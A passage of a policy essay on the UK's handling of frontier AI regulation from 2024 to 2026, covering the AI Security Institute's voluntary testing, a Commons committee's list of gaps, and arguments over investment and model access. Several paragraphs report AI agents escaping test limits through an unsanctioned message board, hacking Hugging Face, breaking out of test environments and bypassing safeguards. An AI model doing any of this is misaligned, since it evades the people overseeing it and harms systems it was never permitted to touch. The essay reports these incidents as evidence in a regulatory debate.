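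Labour did better on its smaller promises. It set up the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. The cyber clause would be a partial step towards the main pledge if the bill passed and ministers used the powers. The manifesto set no deadline, so Labour could still pass the promised law before the next election, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill for it.

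## What has happened since 2024 on the points in dispute

Labour has passed no law on frontier AI, so the voluntary testing that the Conservatives set up has continued for more than two years under a government that had promised to replace it. In that time, models have become far more capable, and some have caused accidents. There is now evidence on three of the questions disputed in 2024: whether voluntary testing is enough, whether a British law would drive companies or models away, and whether it is too early to legislate.

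### What the Institute has tested

The Institute's access to models was patchy when the Conservatives left office. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee's last report before the election had found the Institute unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

The Institute's access to models then improved. Late in 2024 the Institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In a Commons debate in December 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the Institute had tested more than 30 models and had worked with companies to strengthen their safeguards, for example against help with biological weapons (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister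 said the Institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model.

That is a much better record than in spring 2024, and the government achieved it without any legal power. But "engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to weeks of testing. Narayan did not tell MPs how many of the 30 models the Institute had seen before release, or whether a company had ever held one back because of the Institute's findings.

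The arrangement still depended on companies' goodwill. In July 2025 an MP asked how the government would make companies honour their promises from the Seoul summit. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that "we expect all signatories" to stand by them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the December debate, Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, said she did not completely agree with the government that companies were conforming with international agreements.

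In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The incident happened during the company's own tests, so even a thorough check before release may come too late to prevent one like it.

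### The ten gaps in "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case against the voluntary system in a report on 18 November 2026, just over five weeks after opening its inquiry. At the first session, on 13 October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

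The committee praised the Institute's work but found ten gaps around it. No statute lets the government demand access to a model. Nobody independent has to verify a company's claim that its model is safe, although the company's revenue may depend on that claim. If the company and the Institute disagree about the danger, ministers have no power to restrict or halt the model's deployment.

Some of the other gaps arise before a model is released. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. Controls on training, containment and a company's internal use of an unreleased model are insufficient, and the Hugging Face incident is an example. Companies do not have to produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, or to report incidents. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, especially of open-weight models,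 which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. It found that people harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress and that whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

Its remedies included targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but it said neither would be enough without international agreement.

The committee is most persuasive on access and incident reporting. Those duties would place little burden on a well-run company, and the government would no longer have to rely on companies volunteering information. The case for a power to stop a model is less clear. Ministers could bar a company from offering a model in Britain, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The power would protect Britain mainly from the mistakes of its own users, though it might also lead companies that want British customers to take the Institute's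 warnings more seriously.

Independent verification has already caused an argument. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before senior MPs on 30 November, the committee's chair told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company used AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A company may have good reasons to redact, such as keeping attack methods secret, but under a voluntary system it also decides how much of the criticism the public reads. Burnham will take four principles to the G20: independent verification, human control, transparency and "AI for good". He called them the start of a conversation, so they put no duty on anyone yet.

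It would be much easier to judge whether voluntary testing is enough with a record of how long the Institute had each major model before release, what it warned about, and what the company changed. If companies have regularly fixed problems or delayed releases, a law would mostly protect against their changing their minds. Even one serious warning that a company ignored would make the case for compulsory testing much stronger.

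### Would a law drive away companies or models?

Kemi Badenoch, who succeeded Sunak as Conservative leader, told a conference in Westminster on 6 July 2026 that Britain must not overregulate to the point where AI companies "don't even come here in the first place". *Kemi Badenoch* (Koopman, 2026) reported her warning alongside new figures from HSBC Innovation Banking and the data company Dealroom. According to those figures, British AI start-ups raised a record $12.6 billion in the first half of the year, almost three quarters of all venture capital invested in the country.

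Those figures show that two years of Labour promising a frontier AI law had not driven investors away, although by 2026 many of them may have stopped believing the promise. They do not show that investors would accept such a law, because there wasn't one. Badenoch also complained of weak capital markets and said that industrial energy costs four times as much as in the United States. If she is right about energy, its price probably matters far more to someone choosing a site for a data centre than a duty to submit a few models for testing.

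The committee argued almost the reverse, that businesses and the public will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. In the December 2025 debate, Dodds cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. Such answers are weak evidence of what people will buy, but Badenoch offered no evidence to the contrary.

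On 6 December 2026 the Labour business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the stronger argument against a law, telling the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a report in The Guardian that officials feared the Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created.

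Badenoch and Reynolds both concluded that Britain should be wary of regulating companies, though she was talking about where they set up and he about where they release their products. Reynolds's position is very hard to reconcile with the manifesto he was elected on, which promised binding rules without waiting for other countries.

The officials' fear deserves to be taken seriously, because early access is the voluntary system's main achievement. Giving enforcement to a separate body would let the Institute concentrate on research, though companies would still worry about what information the two bodies shared. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company would then have to give up its British customers to escape the rules, a significant loss, though a smaller one than losing the whole European Union market.

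The EU offers the best comparison so far. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice that helps companies comply with them, while Meta refused. In the figures Smith cited against the cyber bill, the share of delayed or withheld releases was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, which had no such law. The EU's privacy and competition rules probably account for part of that gap. A law therefore reduces access somewhat, but developers released the great majority of their models in Europe on time.

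US government action interrupted Britain's access to advanced AI models in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) said that the White House appeared to have sole discretion over the limits and that they had alarmed Europeans.

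Reynolds could fairly reply that this makes caution wiser, since a president who can cut off Britain's access to models might do so over a law he disliked. There are signs of such pressure. Chatham House noted that the US Embassy had warned Britain over its ban on social media for under-16s, and that a technology deal promising £150 billion of investment was reportedly on hold. But those disputes were over policies other than AI law. If Washington may withhold models for its own reasons, having no AI law protects Britain less than Reynolds suggested.

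The companies may be less hostile than ministers assume. Burnham told MPs that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, had said intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. They may have meant a global agreement, and could still resist rules that applied only in Britain. A public statement from a large developer on whether it would withhold models from a country that required testing would be better evidence than these guesses. Release dates in Britain, the EU and the United States over the next year or two would be better still, provided researchers could separate the effect of the AI rules from other causes.

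### Is it still too early?

Sunak argued for waiting on the grounds that nobody understood AI well enough to write sensible laws for it. The gravest risks he described in 2023 were forecasts, but the committee's 2026 report described incidents in which agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Constantin reported the Institute's finding that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

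In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They believed that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI had assisted a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He was counting reports rather than attacks, so better detection may explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

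There is still a case for waiting. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) noted that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Institute's directors called themselves "highly uncertain". They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

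That last finding is alarming, and it also makes a law harder to draft. Parliament cannot usefully order companies to adopt a reliable method of controlling advanced AI if nobody has one. It could still require them to report failures, or to show their evidence before a release.

Labour ministers have nonetheless kept answering much as the Conservatives did. In April 2026 an MP asked Narayan about the merits of independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that Britain preferred to regulate nearly all AI according to how people use it, and that the Institute's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The first part of his reply did not address the question, which was about the small minority of systems not covered by that approach. The second part described work the Institute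 had already been doing for nearly two and a half years.

Opinion in Parliament has also shifted on the ordinary uses of AI. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the sectoral approach. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused" and said that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, which was the problem in the Conservative government's own example of the biased hiring tool. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and specialist equality lawyer, said in the December debate that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described. This is more likely because rejected applicants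 seldom learn that a machine was involved, let alone how it reached its decision, than because such discrimination is rare.

More incidents will not by themselves settle when to regulate, because one side can treat each accident as a reason to act and the other as a reason to study the problem further. A more useful test is whether anyone knows what complying with each proposed duty would involve. Companies already report incidents and give access to their models voluntarily, so they and officials know what those duties would require. They do not yet know how to meet a duty to keep a highly capable system under control, and a premature standard might give false comfort.

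### What Conservatives have said since the election

Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives in the December 2025 debate, attacked Labour for promising binding regulation and then repeatedly putting it off. He said the uncertainty damaged public confidence and had a "chilling knock-on effect on investment and innovation". This was a fair criticism, but he did not propose a frontier AI law himself, and he warned against following the EU. Ruling out a law might satisfy businesses that want certainty, but it would do less for public confidence.

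He was more willing to act on particular harms. He welcomed the government's measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and pressed ministers on whether the Online Safety Act covered chatbots that promote suicide or self-harm. The party had made the same distinction in its 2024 manifesto, which promised a deepfake offence but did not mention AI models.

Spencer said it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe protocols on AI development, and he wanted Britain to build up its own capabilities, including for defence. This differs sharply from Sunak's enthusiasm for summits, though Spencer claimed credit for Bletchley and the Institute. He has a point about verification, because an agreement that some countries secretly ignore could leave the others weaker. But this argument is stronger against relying on a treaty than against testing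 the models that companies sell in Britain.

Badenoch sounded more fatalistic the following July. "The cat's out of the bag," she said of AI. "We can't control it." She wanted Britain to be good at developing the technology and to keep its AI companies at home. By the end of November, Burnham, the Labour prime minister, was praising Sunak for founding the Institute, which he called "a global asset".

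Not every Conservative agrees with the leadership's emphasis. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 by arguing for a cross-sector AI bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Such a bill would go much further than Labour's pledge on frontier models.
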